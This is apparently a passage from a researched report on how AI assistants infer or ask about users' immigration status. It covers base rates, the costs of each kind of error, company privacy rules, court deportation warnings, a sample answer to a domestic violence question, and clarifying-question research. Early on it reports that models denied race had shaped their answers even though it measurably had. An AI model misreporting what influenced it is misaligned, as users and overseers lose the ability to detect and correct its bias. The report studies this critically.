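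The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its answer. When Llama 3.1 405B answered no to Hispanic users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were on average 34% Hispanic, compared with 26% when the request gave no sign of race. When users had only hinted at their race, the models acknowledged considering it in at most 7.7% of cases.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied three small open models using simulated users who chatted about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some stereotypically linked to a group. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify which group a model associated with the user from the model's internal activity. Stereotyped topics substantially changed the probe's results, including for Hispanic users. With Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified the user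 as Asian in 98.8% of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics and in 7.4% of neutral ones.

When users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time, but their assumptions showed in responses to other requests. For example, after a chat about stereotypically Asian topics, a user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. If immigration status works the same way, users could not learn an assistant's assumptions about their status by asking it.

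It did not always help when users stated the facts. When Gemma's users introduced themselves as white and then discussed stereotypically Hispanic or Asian interests, the probe picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The researchers largely fixed this by shifting the model's internal activity towards the stated identity. But when users had stated nothing, shifting it towards "no information" failed, and the model's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

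These models are old and small by today's standards, and current assistants may behave better. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether removing the internal signal also removes the change in behaviour. Little is known about how such guesses affect users over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people using personalised models, but it covered only attributes they had stated and calls the effect of inferred ones an important gap.

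### What makes people assume someone is undocumented

Language models learn from text that people write, so they may pick up people's assumptions about who is undocumented. Flores and Schachter (2018), in *Who are the “Illegals”?*, measured those assumptions. They showed 1,515 non-Hispanic white Americans randomly varied profiles of immigrants and asked them whether they suspected each person of being in the country illegally. National origin, social class and criminal background all strongly affected their answers.

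Schachter told Pacific Standard that a criminal record raised suspicion that an immigrant was in the country illegally more than being Mexican did, among both Democrats and Republicans. The two groups disagreed about immigrants who received government benefits, according to WashU's *White Americans see many immigrants as ‘illegal’ until proven otherwise, survey finds*. Receiving benefits should generally count as a sign of legal status, since most federal programmes exclude undocumented people.

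An assistant that had absorbed the same associations would make predictable mistakes. It might assume that a Guatemalan cleaner with an old shoplifting conviction is undocumented, and that an English software engineer whose visa expired last year is a legal resident. It would be especially likely to misjudge the status of people who ask whether to plead guilty, and for them a mistake could have very serious consequences. No study has tested whether models make these particular assumptions.

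### How often would a guess be wrong?

Suppose that 1,000 people in the United States write to an assistant in Spanish, and that 200 of them are undocumented. In their messages, 60% of the undocumented users and 20% of the others express fear of the police. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Shows fear of the police | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 160 | 640 | 800 |
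| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Only 120 of the 280 people who show fear (43%) are undocumented, so an assistant that labelled all 280 as undocumented would be wrong more often than right. Fear is three times as common among the undocumented users, but the other group is four times as large.

It would also miss the 80 undocumented users who show no fear, making 240 errors in total. An assistant that assumed nobody was undocumented would make 200. The clue still has some value, since it identifies 120 people who would otherwise get advice meant for someone else. Whether that justifies mislabelling 160 others depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

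The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is 20% here. Pew Research Center's latest estimate is in *U.S. Unauthorized Immigrant Population Reached a Record 14 Million in 2023* (2025), which The Latino Newsletter quotes as 4.1% of everyone in the country and 27% of those born abroad. People who write in Spanish include many immigrants and many people born in the United States, so their rate probably lies between the two. Because Pew also counts people with temporary protection, 20% is rather high for people with no permission at all.

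If the base rate were 10%, a user who showed fear would have a 25% chance of being undocumented. With a base rate of 27%, the chance would be 53%, so an assistant that assumed such a user was undocumented would still be wrong almost half the time.

The base rate also varies by place and changes over time. CBS News' *U.S. immigrant population sees first decline in decades after record 2023 peak* puts the unauthorised population of Texas at 2.1 million in 2023, or about 7% of the state's residents. Since then the national unauthorised population has risen and probably fallen again. A monthly federal survey counted almost 3 million fewer non-citizens in June 2026 than in January 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Undocumented immigration population reached as high as 15.8M, report finds*, although that group includes people with visas and green cards. A model trained on older text would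 start from the wrong base rate.

The assumed difference in fear may be too large. Using the figures from Theodore's survey, 70% for undocumented Latinos and 30% for US-born Latinos, lowers the probability from 43% to 37%. Survey answers are not the same as what people type into a chat, but they suggest that many citizens share the fear.

More clues would help if they were independent. In the example, the odds that a user is undocumented start at 1 to 4. A clue that is three times as common among undocumented people as among others raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise them to 9 to 4, or 69%. But clues about immigration status tend to occur together. Someone who fears the police because of their status will often fear hospitals for the same reason, so the second fear adds much less evidence than an independent clue would, and an assistant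 that counted both in full would be too confident.

### Two kinds of error

A wrong guess can go in either direction, and which error does more harm depends on what the user has asked.

| Request | If a citizen is treated as undocumented | If an undocumented user is treated as a citizen |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe to call the police?" | They may not call, and stay with a violent partner. | They may call without preparing for a check of their name. |
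| "Can I fly home for a funeral?" | They lose time checking, or miss the funeral. | They may be unable to return for years. |
| "How do I register to vote?" | They may miss an election. | They may face prosecution and deportation. |
| "Can I get food benefits?" | They may go without help they are entitled to. | They may apply, be refused, and leave their details with a government office. |

For travel and voting, treating an undocumented user as a citizen is clearly worse than the reverse. The consequences can last for decades, while a citizen would usually discover the mistake by checking an official website. The difference is much smaller for the question about the police, because a citizen could die if a warning keeps them from calling. An assistant therefore can't reduce harm just by assuming the most precarious status whenever it is unsure.

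Some users can also notice the error more easily than others. A citizen who reads "because you are undocumented" will normally know at once that it is wrong. An undocumented user who gets a citizen's answer sees nothing odd about it, since the only sign of the mistake is a missing warning. People with a status in between, such as a green card holder whom the assistant takes for a citizen, have the same problem.

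### Silent guesses and stated assumptions

If an assistant guesses a user's status and adapts its answer without saying so, the user can't correct a wrong guess. Suppose it decides that the Houston user is undocumented and puts a long passage about ICE before the advice to call 911. If the user is actually a citizen, they might conclude that calling is dangerous for everyone, without realising that the assistant assumed they were undocumented.

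Stating the assumption gives the user a chance to object, but the uncorrected errors in Kaneko and colleagues' simulation suggest that many will not. A user who objects by saying "No, I have a green card" has disclosed their status, and one who says nothing may appear to confirm the guess. If the assistant writes "I'm assuming you are undocumented", it has in effect asked the question directly and supplied the most alarming answer.

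The assistant could write "I'm assuming you are a US citizen," which would be easier to read. This mentions no sensitive status and tells noncitizens that the answer may not apply to them. But an undocumented user would have to reveal something about their status to get the advice they need, while a citizen would not.

How people feel about such guesses depends on the subject, but also on whether the guess is accurate and who uses it. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories, and asked them to judge 215 of these inferences. The participants were more often curious than upset, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. This was mainly because the inference misrepresented them, or because it was correct but they did not want the system to know or use it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers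 and outside apps using the inferences than with the company that ran the assistant doing so.

A guess that someone is undocumented could easily offend, because it is often wrong, and when it is right, the person has good reason to hide their status. The participants had also volunteered to see what a model could infer about them, so someone who had only asked about the police might take such a guess worse.

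### What the companies' rules cover

Google vice-president Woodward (2026) writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Google aims to keep Gemini from making "proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", though Gemini will discuss such data if the user asks. The post describes a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and other Google services. Users can correct Gemini when it gets something wrong. The post does not mention immigration status, and it describes an aim rather than a guarantee.

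*Gemini System Prompt* (mkaramuk, 2026) contains a more specific rule. A GitHub user posted the text in May, and it is supposedly the standing instructions Google gives its Gemini model, though Google has not published it. It lists national origin, citizenship status, immigration status and being a victim of crime as sensitive. The prompt bars the model from ever inferring sensitive data from Search or YouTube, and from including such data in a reply unless the user explicitly requests it.

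If the text is genuine, it would discourage Gemini from telling the Houston user "since you are undocumented". Its ban on inferring sensitive data mentions only Search and YouTube, so it does not clearly cover a guess based on the chat itself, though the prompt also warns against "speculative reasoning". It also forbids opening phrases such as "Since you" and "Based on", so that personal details blend into the answer. This makes a reply sound natural when the detail is a favourite film genre, but when it is a guess about immigration status, the rule would remove the words that might have alerted the user to a mistake.

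ConductAtlas' *No Sensitive Data Inference Processing* (2026), a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's privacy policy as stating that the company does not process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". Read literally, the clause covers using sensitive data to infer other things, so it probably doesn't cover guessing a sensitive fact from ordinary data, such as a language and a city.

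The wording also resembles the exception in California's privacy law for companies that do not use sensitive information to infer characteristics, so the clause may serve mainly to establish that OpenAI qualifies for that exception. ConductAtlas found the clause in a version of the policy labelled "ROW", which presumably means "rest of world", so it is unclear which users it protects. The clause does not amount to a promise that ChatGPT will never guess a user's immigration status.

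A rule against guessing need not make an assistant much less helpful. Kaneko and colleagues instructed two models not to state, assume or ask users to confirm any personal attribute that the user had not raised. The share of replies that did any of these fell from 54% to 12%. Helpfulness ratings did not fall, although the replies followed on slightly less well from earlier conversations. But the requests were everyday ones, and most probably had the same answer for everyone. The rule could reduce helpfulness more when the advice depends on immigration status.

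### The case for limited inference

An assistant that never inferred a user's status would be tiresome. Someone who asks what to bring to their naturalisation interview almost certainly has a green card, and would not want to confirm it or read advice meant for tourists. Inferring their status carries almost no risk.

Refusing to infer a user's status doesn't make an assistant neutral either. When Kantharuban and colleagues removed every sign of race from a request, the recommendations were close to those white users received. Users from other groups had to reveal more about themselves to get equally suitable answers. An assistant that ignored every hint about immigration might similarly default to advice for citizens, and the people with the most to lose would have to explain why it doesn't fit them.

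*GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of how much models can infer from people's writing, instructs the model not to guess from stereotypes, to use indirect clues only when they are concrete and clearly about the user, and otherwise to answer "Unknown". These instructions would make a reasonable starting point for an assistant. Under them, it could conclude that the person with the naturalisation interview is a permanent resident, but it could not infer the Houston user's status from their Spanish.

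A user's fear of the police could still prompt the assistant to add two sentences about immigration to its reply. A 43% chance is high enough to justify that, though far too low to justify treating the user as undocumented. A citizen who doesn't need the sentences loses a few seconds. The assistant would be guessing which subjects might matter to the user, without having to work out the user's status.

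Language is a poor basis even for deciding who sees the extra sentences. If only people who wrote in Spanish saw them, many citizens would receive them and an undocumented user who wrote in English would not. People who came to the country as small children often write in English, and in the Florida hospital survey, those who answered in English were more likely to have hesitated to seek care. The user's question is a better guide, since "What happens if I call the police?" can involve the same risk in any language.

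## Can one answer serve users with and without legal status?

Federal criminal courts in the United States already give advice that depends on immigration status without asking about anyone's status. Before accepting a guilty plea, a judge must tell every defendant, including US citizens, that a noncitizen who is convicted may be removed from the country, denied citizenship and refused entry in future. The judge must also make sure that the defendant understands this. The Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2013) added this requirement as Rule 11(b)(1)(O), which took effect in December 2013.

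### A warning for every defendant

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules* (Raggi, 2012) explains the drafting committee's reasons for the rule. In *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), the Supreme Court had held that defence lawyers must advise non-citizen clients about the risk of deportation, and the committee wanted judges to mention this risk too. It concluded that telling every defendant was most effective and efficient. Immigration law is complicated and Congress often changes it, so a short, plain warning would stay accurate longer than a detailed one. Some judges who had tried to give individual advice had got it wrong. Asking defendants about their citizenship could also lead them to incriminate themselves.

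The National Immigration Project's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 11* (2011) explains that last danger. Prosecutors must prove that a person is foreign to convict them of entering the country illegally or returning after a deportation. A defendant who answered the judge's question during a drug case could give prosecutors evidence for a second case. A defendant who expected the question might also hide facts from their own lawyer. At least ten states already barred judges from requiring an answer.

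California, one of those states, has required a similar warning since 1978. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 281* (2025) now requires judges to read it word for word. A defendant who hears it can ask for more time to think. If the judge leaves it out and the conviction could lead to deportation, the defendant can withdraw the plea.

The committee's reasons apply fairly well to an AI assistant. Models also make mistakes when they apply immigration law to an individual, the law changes faster than their training, and a user's answer stays on record. One reason applies less well, because noncitizens are a much smaller share of chatbot users than of federal defendants. Raggi notes that 48% of the defendants sentenced in federal courts in 2011 were not citizens, so nearly half the people who heard the warning could need it.

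### When people think a warning is not for them

A general warning is easy to dismiss. California's official warning to defendants says that a conviction "may" have immigration consequences, but many judges had been saying "will". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 281* (2025) reports objections to both words. The defence lawyers who sponsored the bill objected that "will" sounds as if the judge has studied the person's case, so the person may see no need to ask a lawyer. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office replied that "may" is too weak, because defendants who later face deportation say they did not think the warning applied to them.

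Prosecutors have an interest in making convictions hard to overturn, but the state's highest court had already agreed with them about how people hear the word. In *People v. Patterson* (2017), it held that the standard warning did not stop a defendant from later seeking to withdraw a plea. A person can know that some convictions lead to deportation without knowing that theirs makes it mandatory. The court quoted a federal judge who compared this to how people board planes knowing that one could crash, but would not board if told that theirs was going to.

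People can disregard a general immigration warning that applies to them, as the Supreme Court described in *Lee v. United States* (2017), reproduced on FindLaw. Jae Lee, a restaurant owner with a green card, faced a drug charge. The judge warned him that a conviction could lead to deportation and asked whether that affected his decision about pleading guilty. Lee said yes. When the judge asked how, Lee said he did not understand and turned to his lawyer, who told him it was a "standard warning". He pleaded guilty, and the conviction made his deportation mandatory. The warning had alarmed him, as intended, but it did not show whether it applied to him, and his lawyer got that wrong. A chatbot user usually has no lawyer to ask and may decide alone that a line about immigration is boilerplate.

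Courts can also treat the warning as a substitute for proper advice. *Padilla Unfulfilled* (Assad, 2026) describes a Maryland case in which a lawyer had advised a client badly. A federal court held that this had done the client no harm because the judge had read out the usual warning, but an appeals court reversed the decision. *Padilla v. Kentucky* (Lang, 2012) examines the same problem. The American Judges Association's *Just How Specific Should A Judge Discuss Possible Deportation* (2012) includes an extract arguing that the judge and the lawyer have different jobs and neither can replace the other. An AI company might likewise be tempted to add a closing line such as "this may affect your immigration status, so consult a lawyer" to show that it had warned users, even though the line would give them almost nothing to act on.

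Raggi's report gives no figures on how many defendants change their plea after hearing the warning, so the warning's benefit is largely an assumption. The court cases suggest that a conditional answer should improve on the warning by naming the facts that make a risk or a protection apply, in words that people can check against their own lives. For example, "If you ever missed an immigration hearing" is harder to dismiss than "if you are not a citizen, there may be consequences".

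### Advice to keep status out of the chat

Some users will already have heard that they should not tell a chatbot their status. The *Digital Defense Toolkit* (2026), from the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice-AAJC, advises people never to enter their immigration status, name, address or case details into an AI chatbot, because companies store chats and can train models on them. It suggests that instead of writing that they are undocumented and want to know their rights if ICE comes to the door, people can ask, "What are the general rights of immigrants during an ICE encounter?"

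If a user has withheld their immigration status on the advice of a group they trust, an assistant that asks for it would be asking them to go against that advice, and they might reasonably stop trusting the assistant. A conditional answer gives them as much help as it can without requiring them to disclose their status.

The group tells people not to type "case details," which include an old deportation order. Even an assistant that asks only about a deciding fact could therefore be requesting information the group advises against sharing. A user who follows the guide strictly can get advice about such an order only if the assistant raises the subject itself.

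The guide lists a few precautions but does not discuss what people lose by following them. If the Houston user asked about "the rights of immigrants who report domestic violence", the assistant would have no sign that anyone was in danger. The assistant should therefore begin with emergency help even when a question sounds general, in case the user is being hit.

### A full answer to the Houston question

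The user has written, in Spanish, "My partner hits me. What happens if I call the police?" The assistant would reply in Spanish. In English, a conditional answer might read:

> If you are in danger now, call 911. You can call whatever your immigration status, and ask for an interpreter. If your partner might look at this phone, delete this chat after you read it.
>
> When the police arrive, tell them what happened and show them any injuries. Ask for the interpreter even if your partner offers to translate. The police may arrest the person they believe was violent. You can also ask a court to order your partner to stay away from you, which is free and open to everyone. The National Domestic Violence Hotline, 1-800-799-7233, answers day and night in English and Spanish. It can help you find a shelter and plan a safe way to leave.
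>
> Some of the answer depends on facts about you and your partner, but you do not need to tell me which of these apply.
>
> - If you are a US citizen, the government cannot legally deport you.
> - If you are not a citizen and you have ever missed an immigration hearing or had a deportation order, or you are not sure, the police may find an immigration warrant when they check your name, and they may call ICE. In Houston this year, ICE took about one in five of the people the police found this way. If you are safe for now, speak to an immigration lawyer before you decide whether to call. If you are not safe, call 911.
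> - If you are not a citizen and the police arrest you by mistake, do not plead guilty to anything until an immigration lawyer has advised you.
> - If you need legal status, and your partner is your spouse and is a US citizen or has a green card, you may be able to apply on your own. Your partner does not have to know, and you do not need a police report.
> - If you need legal status and that does not describe your partner, reporting the violence and helping the police may let you apply for a visa for crime victims. The wait is long, and ICE could still detain you.
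> - If your partner is not a citizen, a conviction could lead to their deportation.
>
> A lawyer can tell you which of these matters most, and what you tell a lawyer is confidential. This chat does not have that protection, so leave out your name and your immigration status. The hotline can help you find free legal help in Houston.

The answer starts with 911 so that someone who reads only one line gets the most urgent advice. "Whatever your immigration status" addresses the likely fear without the assistant having to ask about status, and a citizen can ignore the phrase. The advice to delete the chat comes early because the partner is the person most likely to read it and could walk in at any moment.

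The opening says that anyone can call, but not that calling is safe for everyone. People who help victims have become more careful about promising safety. A coordinator in Michigan no longer tells domestic abuse victims that ICE won't be at the court, according to ProPublica's *If They Call 911 About Domestic Abuse, Will They Be Deported?* (2026). FOX 26 reports that Houston police officers generally may not ask about citizenship unless they have lawfully detained or arrested the person. The answer leaves out this rule because a name check can still turn up an immigration warrant, so a user who relied on the rule could feel safer than they are.

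The second paragraph gives the advice that is the same for everyone. It comes before the immigration section because every reader can use it and because it is based on older law, which models tend to describe more accurately.

The bullet points are organized by the facts that determine which advice applies, rather than by the names of statuses. Citizens learn from the first that they can skip most of the rest. The second includes people who "are not sure", because a judge can order someone deported after a missed hearing without the person finding out. Perdomo, whom Houston officers handcuffed after she called about a car fire, had been sure her status was in order.

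The answer also needs to explain "one in five", because Houston's mayor has used a very different figure from the same data. FOX 26 reports that Houston police checked people's names 292,975 times between July and September 2026 and recorded 88 immigration matches or contacts with ICE, about 0.03% of the checks. The mayor said he was emphasising the report to counter anyone who would "wrongly alarm the community". But 17 of the 88, or 19%, ended with a transfer to ICE, and the share was almost the same in the previous quarter. The 0.03% describes everyone whose name the police check, most of whom have no immigration warrant, while the 19% describes people who do have one. Giving only the 0.03% would reassure the users who most need the warning, and giving the 19% without saying whom it describes would frighten everyone else.

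The two bullets on legal status stay separate because only one of those routes requires working with the police.

The answer ends by referring the user to a lawyer because its bullet points can only help the user see what to ask about. Naming a particular legal aid office in Houston would be better, but models are poor at local referrals, and a frightened person could waste their one chance to make a private call on a wrong number. The assistant should therefore name an office only after checking the referral.

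### Length and buried advice

The answer is about 400 words long. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, it takes about a minute and 40 seconds to read, including about a minute for the part that depends on the user's situation. Someone reading it on a phone in a locked bathroom may not have that much time.

The committee that wrote Rule 11 had a similar argument. A minority of its members said the speech that judges must give before a plea was already too long, and that each addition would invite another. They worried mostly about the work for judges and the appeals that might follow a judge's mistake, and less about how much defendants could take in. No published study appears to have tested how people in danger read a long chatbot answer. The nearest evidence in this field is the US census experiment, in which more people abandoned the online form when it included a citizenship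 question. If the emergency advice comes first, a user who stops reading at the word "immigration" will already have read it.

The assistant could instead send only the first two paragraphs, which take half a minute to read, and add, "I can also explain what changes for people who are not citizens." A user who replied "yes, please" would reveal very little, since a citizen might ask on behalf of a relative. But users would have to know that they need the rest. If a woman married to a citizen has never heard that she can apply for status on her own, she might think the offer was only about risks and decline it. The shorter answer would suit a user who seems to be in immediate danger better than one who is planning ahead.

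An assistant can also shorten an answer by cutting details that don't affect the user's decision. The answer above leaves out the name of the U visa, which agency decides and how many the government grants each year, because none of these affects whether to call tonight.

### The wrong bullet point

An assistant that asks about status can notice when the reply makes no sense, but if it gives a conditional answer instead, it never learns which part the user followed, and the user may follow the wrong one. An asylum applicant with a work permit might think "if you need legal status" doesn't apply to them, even though the permit can end when the asylum claim does. Someone who became a citizen as a child without knowing it might follow the advice for people without legal status and spend a week looking for an immigration lawyer before calling the police.

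Describing facts in ordinary language reduces these mistakes. Most people can say whether they are married, and many remember a letter about a court date, but far fewer could say whether their protection from deportation counts as a status. However, people do not know some of the important facts. Nobody can check whether their name is in the police database, so the assistant can only describe the usual reasons for being listed and tell people who are unsure to treat it as possible.

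The user might also apply two bullet points and miss a third. In the Houston answer, an undocumented woman with a citizen husband should read the points on warrants, mistaken arrests and applying alone. If she stopped at the warning about ICE, she would learn about the danger but not the protections. An assistant could prevent this by putting the protections first, but a user who then hurried to call without learning about the warrant check could fairly complain. The answer above puts the risk first because the user asked what happens if they call.

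### Too many statuses

American immigration law has dozens of statuses, and an answer with a paragraph for each would be useless. The number falls sharply once the assistant separates only those people who need different advice. Four facts do most of the work in the Houston case:

| Fact | Who it may apply to |
|---|---|
| A missed hearing or an old deportation order | Asylum applicants, people with TPS, undocumented people |
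| A mistaken arrest | Every non-citizen, including green card holders |
| An abusive spouse with citizenship or a green card | Visa holders, people with temporary protection, undocumented people |
| A partner who is not a citizen | Anyone, including citizens |

The same status appears in several rows, and each row covers several statuses, so sorting users by status first would have made the answer longer but no more exact.

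The answer still does not cover some people, such as the spouse of a temporary worker or someone whose green card is conditional on the marriage. Each case would need its own bullet point, which would take everyone else a few more seconds to read. The assistant has to leave some of these cases to a lawyer, and the people affected will not know that the answer left them out.

Every extra bullet point is also another legal claim that the model could get wrong. If each of five claims independently had a 90% chance of being right, all five would be right only 59% of the time. The risk to each user is smaller, because they mainly rely on the one or two claims that apply to them. But a long conditional answer is hard for the company to keep correct, especially in Houston, where the instructions to police changed several times in 2026.

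### Alarm

A citizen who asks about calling the police and reads about deportation might wonder whether the assistant assumes they lack legal status. They might also get the impression that calling is risky. The first bullet point is meant to prevent this, but it works only if they read it.

Experience from courts is mildly encouraging. According to Raggi, Jack Schisler, a federal public defender in Arkansas, told the rules committee that judges in his district already gave the immigration warning and that he saw no harm in every defendant hearing it. This is one lawyer's impression, and the defendants had lawyers with them and had already faced worse news than an immigration warning.

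Leaving immigration out of the answer would not necessarily keep people calm, either. Harris County's district attorney, Sean Teare, told ABC13 Houston that some victims are more scared of ICE than of the person harming them. A victim with that fear who was told only about police reports and protective orders would still be afraid, and would see that the assistant hadn't addressed the fear.

### When the immigration section is itself a guess

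An assistant could give a conditional answer and still have inferred the user's status. Suppose it includes the immigration bullet points when someone writes in Spanish or signs as Guadalupe, but omits them when someone asks the same question in English and signs as Emily. The phrase "if you are not a citizen" sounds neutral, but the assistant has already used the user's language or name to decide who is likely to be a citizen.

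When the rules committee considered a version of this idea, some argued that conscientious judges did not need a rule because they would give the warning "in appropriate cases". But unless judges ask about citizenship or read the warning to everyone, they have to decide who needs it by accent, name or appearance.

An assistant can likewise decide whether to cover immigration based on the question. If the advice differs a great deal by status, as it does for calling the police, pleading guilty or flying abroad, the assistant should include the immigration part for everyone who asks, and it should leave that part out when status hardly matters, as with a broken heater. The user's language should determine only the language of the reply. If the user has already stated their status, the assistant can drop the parts that do not apply.

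An assistant that gives everyone the immigration section can still be biased in less obvious ways. It might put the section first for Spanish speakers, or give them six bullet points and English speakers one sentence. A company could check by sending the same question thousands of times, changing only the language or the name, and comparing how often the section appears, where it appears and how long it is. Asking the model whether the name affected its answer would not be enough, since Kantharuban and colleagues found that models rarely report such influences.

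Location is a harder case. The assistant needs to know a user's city to describe local police practice, and it can give everyone in Houston the same description whatever their name. But if it also used Houston's large immigrant population to decide whether to mention immigration, an undocumented user in a small Iowa town would get less help because few immigrants live there.

### Text that few readers need

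The obvious objection to this rule is that it makes many people read something written for a few. Suppose 1,000 people across the United States ask what happens if they call the police about a violent partner. If they resemble the population as a whole, about 41 are unauthorised immigrants, based on Pew Research Center's count. The other 959 have an extra minute of text to read. The judge's warning was irrelevant to a smaller share of people, roughly half of federal defendants.

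The immigration information is also useful to some of the 959 users with legal status, such as those who have a green card or visa, a partner who could face deportation, or an undocumented parent at home. A citizen who needs none of it can stop after the first bullet point. Someone who does need it may avoid detention, or learn that they can leave their husband without losing the chance to stay in the country. If the only drawback counted is the extra reading time, including the information seems clearly worthwhile.

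Frightening people is a more serious harm than taking up their time. If the immigration section deterred one in every 100 of those 959 people from calling the police, that would be about ten people. That could outweigh the benefit to the 41, some of whom would have called safely without any warning. Nobody has measured the real rate. A company could estimate it fairly cheaply by showing volunteers different versions of the answer and asking whether they would call, although people's predictions about themselves are unreliable.

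The length of the immigration section should therefore also depend on the question. "How do I register to vote?" needs only "You must be a US citizen to register", which takes about two seconds to read. A question about a guilty plea needs one sentence telling every non-citizen to see an immigration lawyer first. The police question needs a longer answer because it involves both a risk and a route to legal status that many people have never heard of. Even there, an assistant could give everyone two sentences that mention both, and keep the full list for users who ask for it or bring up immigration themselves.

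## If an assistant asks, how should it ask?

José Padilla had held a green card for about 40 years and served in the Vietnam War when Kentucky charged him with transporting marijuana in his lorry. His lawyer told him not to worry about his immigration status because he had been in the country so long. He pleaded guilty, and the conviction made his deportation almost certain. His appeal became *Padilla v. Kentucky*, the 2010 ruling that requires defence lawyers to advise noncitizen clients about deportation. A lawyer must tell a client if the law clearly makes them deportable, but if the law is unclear, the lawyer only has to warn that the charge may have immigration consequences.

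A lawyer cannot do this without finding out which clients are not citizens. To give the clearer kind of advice, the lawyer usually also needs to know the client's immigration status, arrival date and any earlier convictions.

Legal aid offices also have to ask if they get money from the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit funded by Congress that pays for much of the free civil legal help in the United States. Its rule on noncitizens, 45 CFR 1626, bars those offices from representing most undocumented people. Someone who says they are a citizen signs a statement, and an eligible noncitizen shows a document. The rule requires neither for brief advice by telephone.

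The rule makes an exception for victims of abuse. An office can help them whatever their status, as long as the legal work relates to the abuse, and it does not have to record their status. The Houston user has already mentioned the violence, which is the deciding fact at this stage, so a good screener could establish that the office can help without asking about immigration. An assistant that knows the general rule but not the exception might wrongly tell an undocumented victim that legal aid will turn them away.

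### What protects a client who answers

When a client tells a lawyer "I have no papers," the lawyer has a professional duty to keep it confidential, and attorney-client privilege normally applies. These protections cover only what the client says, so the government can still prove the client's status from its own records. The lawyer can also explain the reason for asking in a sentence: "I ask every client this, because a guilty plea can get some people deported."

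An assistant can provide only one of these three protections by itself, by saying why it is asking. It has no duty of confidentiality, and a court may refuse to treat chats as privileged, as happened in *Heppner*.

Pham and Garcia (2025), in *AI for Good*, propose something between the two, an app that gathers a client's facts before a legal aid lawyer takes over. They think it could reach people who avoid legal workshops because attending might mark them as undocumented. But they warn that data brokers sell personal information that ends up with immigration enforcement. They suggest keeping names and addresses in a separate encrypted file, so that someone who opened the file with a person's story would not learn whose it was. A general assistant usually stores the story and the identifying details in the same chat.

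### Why models ask too little, or ask badly

Companies train assistants partly on people's rankings of possible next messages in a conversation. Raters never see what a clarifying question would have led to, so it looks incomplete beside a full answer, even one based on a guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models so often assume one meaning and answer without asking.

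They tried rating the later turns instead. A model proposed several questions and direct answers to an ambiguous request, such as one about "football". Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, replied to the questions, and the model then gave each user a final answer. A question beat a direct answer if it led more users to the answer they wanted, and the direct answer won ties.

The researchers tested three small models and scored them from 0 to 100 on how well their answers matched what users wanted. Google's Gemma scored 21.1 when it always answered immediately. When it always asked first, it scored 29.5 if it had learned from ordinary ratings and 33.9 if it had learned from later turns. A version that could choose whether to ask did so about 61% of the time and scored 24.6.

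The simulated users had nothing to hide and answered any question that addressed what they meant. None of them lied or closed the chat. An assistant trained this way on immigration questions would learn that asking about status has almost no downside. A company could correct for this by including simulated users who refuse, leave or falsely claim to be citizens. It should also let the model give a conditional answer, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work. Under their rule for ties, a conditional answer would rank above a question if it served every user as well.

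Developers still train and test models mostly on single answers, according to *When and What to Ask* (2026), so a model that sensibly asks for a missing fact often gets no credit. Instructing a model to ask doesn't solve the problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing fact.

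Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps. A second model, which stays fixed, estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the reply:

gain = log P(right answer, given the request and the reply) − log P(right answer, given the request alone)

For immigration, this would favour narrow questions. Two undocumented women would both answer yes to "Are you undocumented?", but only one might be married to a citizen or green card holder, which is the deciding fact for a VAWA self-petition.

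The benefit of asking also has to justify the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares asking with going ahead and letting the user correct it. This assistant completed more tasks than the alternatives while asking fewer questions. Undocumented users may not notice that an answer was meant for citizens, so an assistant can rely less on them to correct it and has more reason to ask. But it would also have to weigh the risk of leaving a record of their reply.

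### How people react to being questioned

People seem to like clarifying questions about harmless subjects. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it responded. These participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. Their satisfaction with the assistant averaged 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the other half.

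People who had answered questions also checked the assistant's work less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 60% of responses unchanged, compared with 46%. The researchers had planted a mistake in two of every three responses. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these flawed responses, compared with 39% in the other group.

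Participants were more likely to miss a mistake if it was in the part of the response that a question had been about. They accepted 60% of responses with a mistake there, compared with 43% of responses with a mistake elsewhere. Seeing their own preference reflected in a paragraph may have convinced them that the rest of the paragraph was right too.

This is a particular problem for immigration advice. If the Houston user replies that they are married to a citizen, the assistant will explain the self-petition, and the user may trust that explanation more than anything else in the chat. But it depends on recent evidence rules, which models often miss. So after using a user's reply, the assistant should say what needs checking, as in "I'd check with a lawyer what proof of the marriage you need, because the rules changed recently."

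The experiment is much weaker evidence of whether users would welcome a question about status. All the participants spoke English as a first language, were paid to finish and had no reason to fear the questions. Immigrants, however, often say that being asked about their status would keep them from seeking help.

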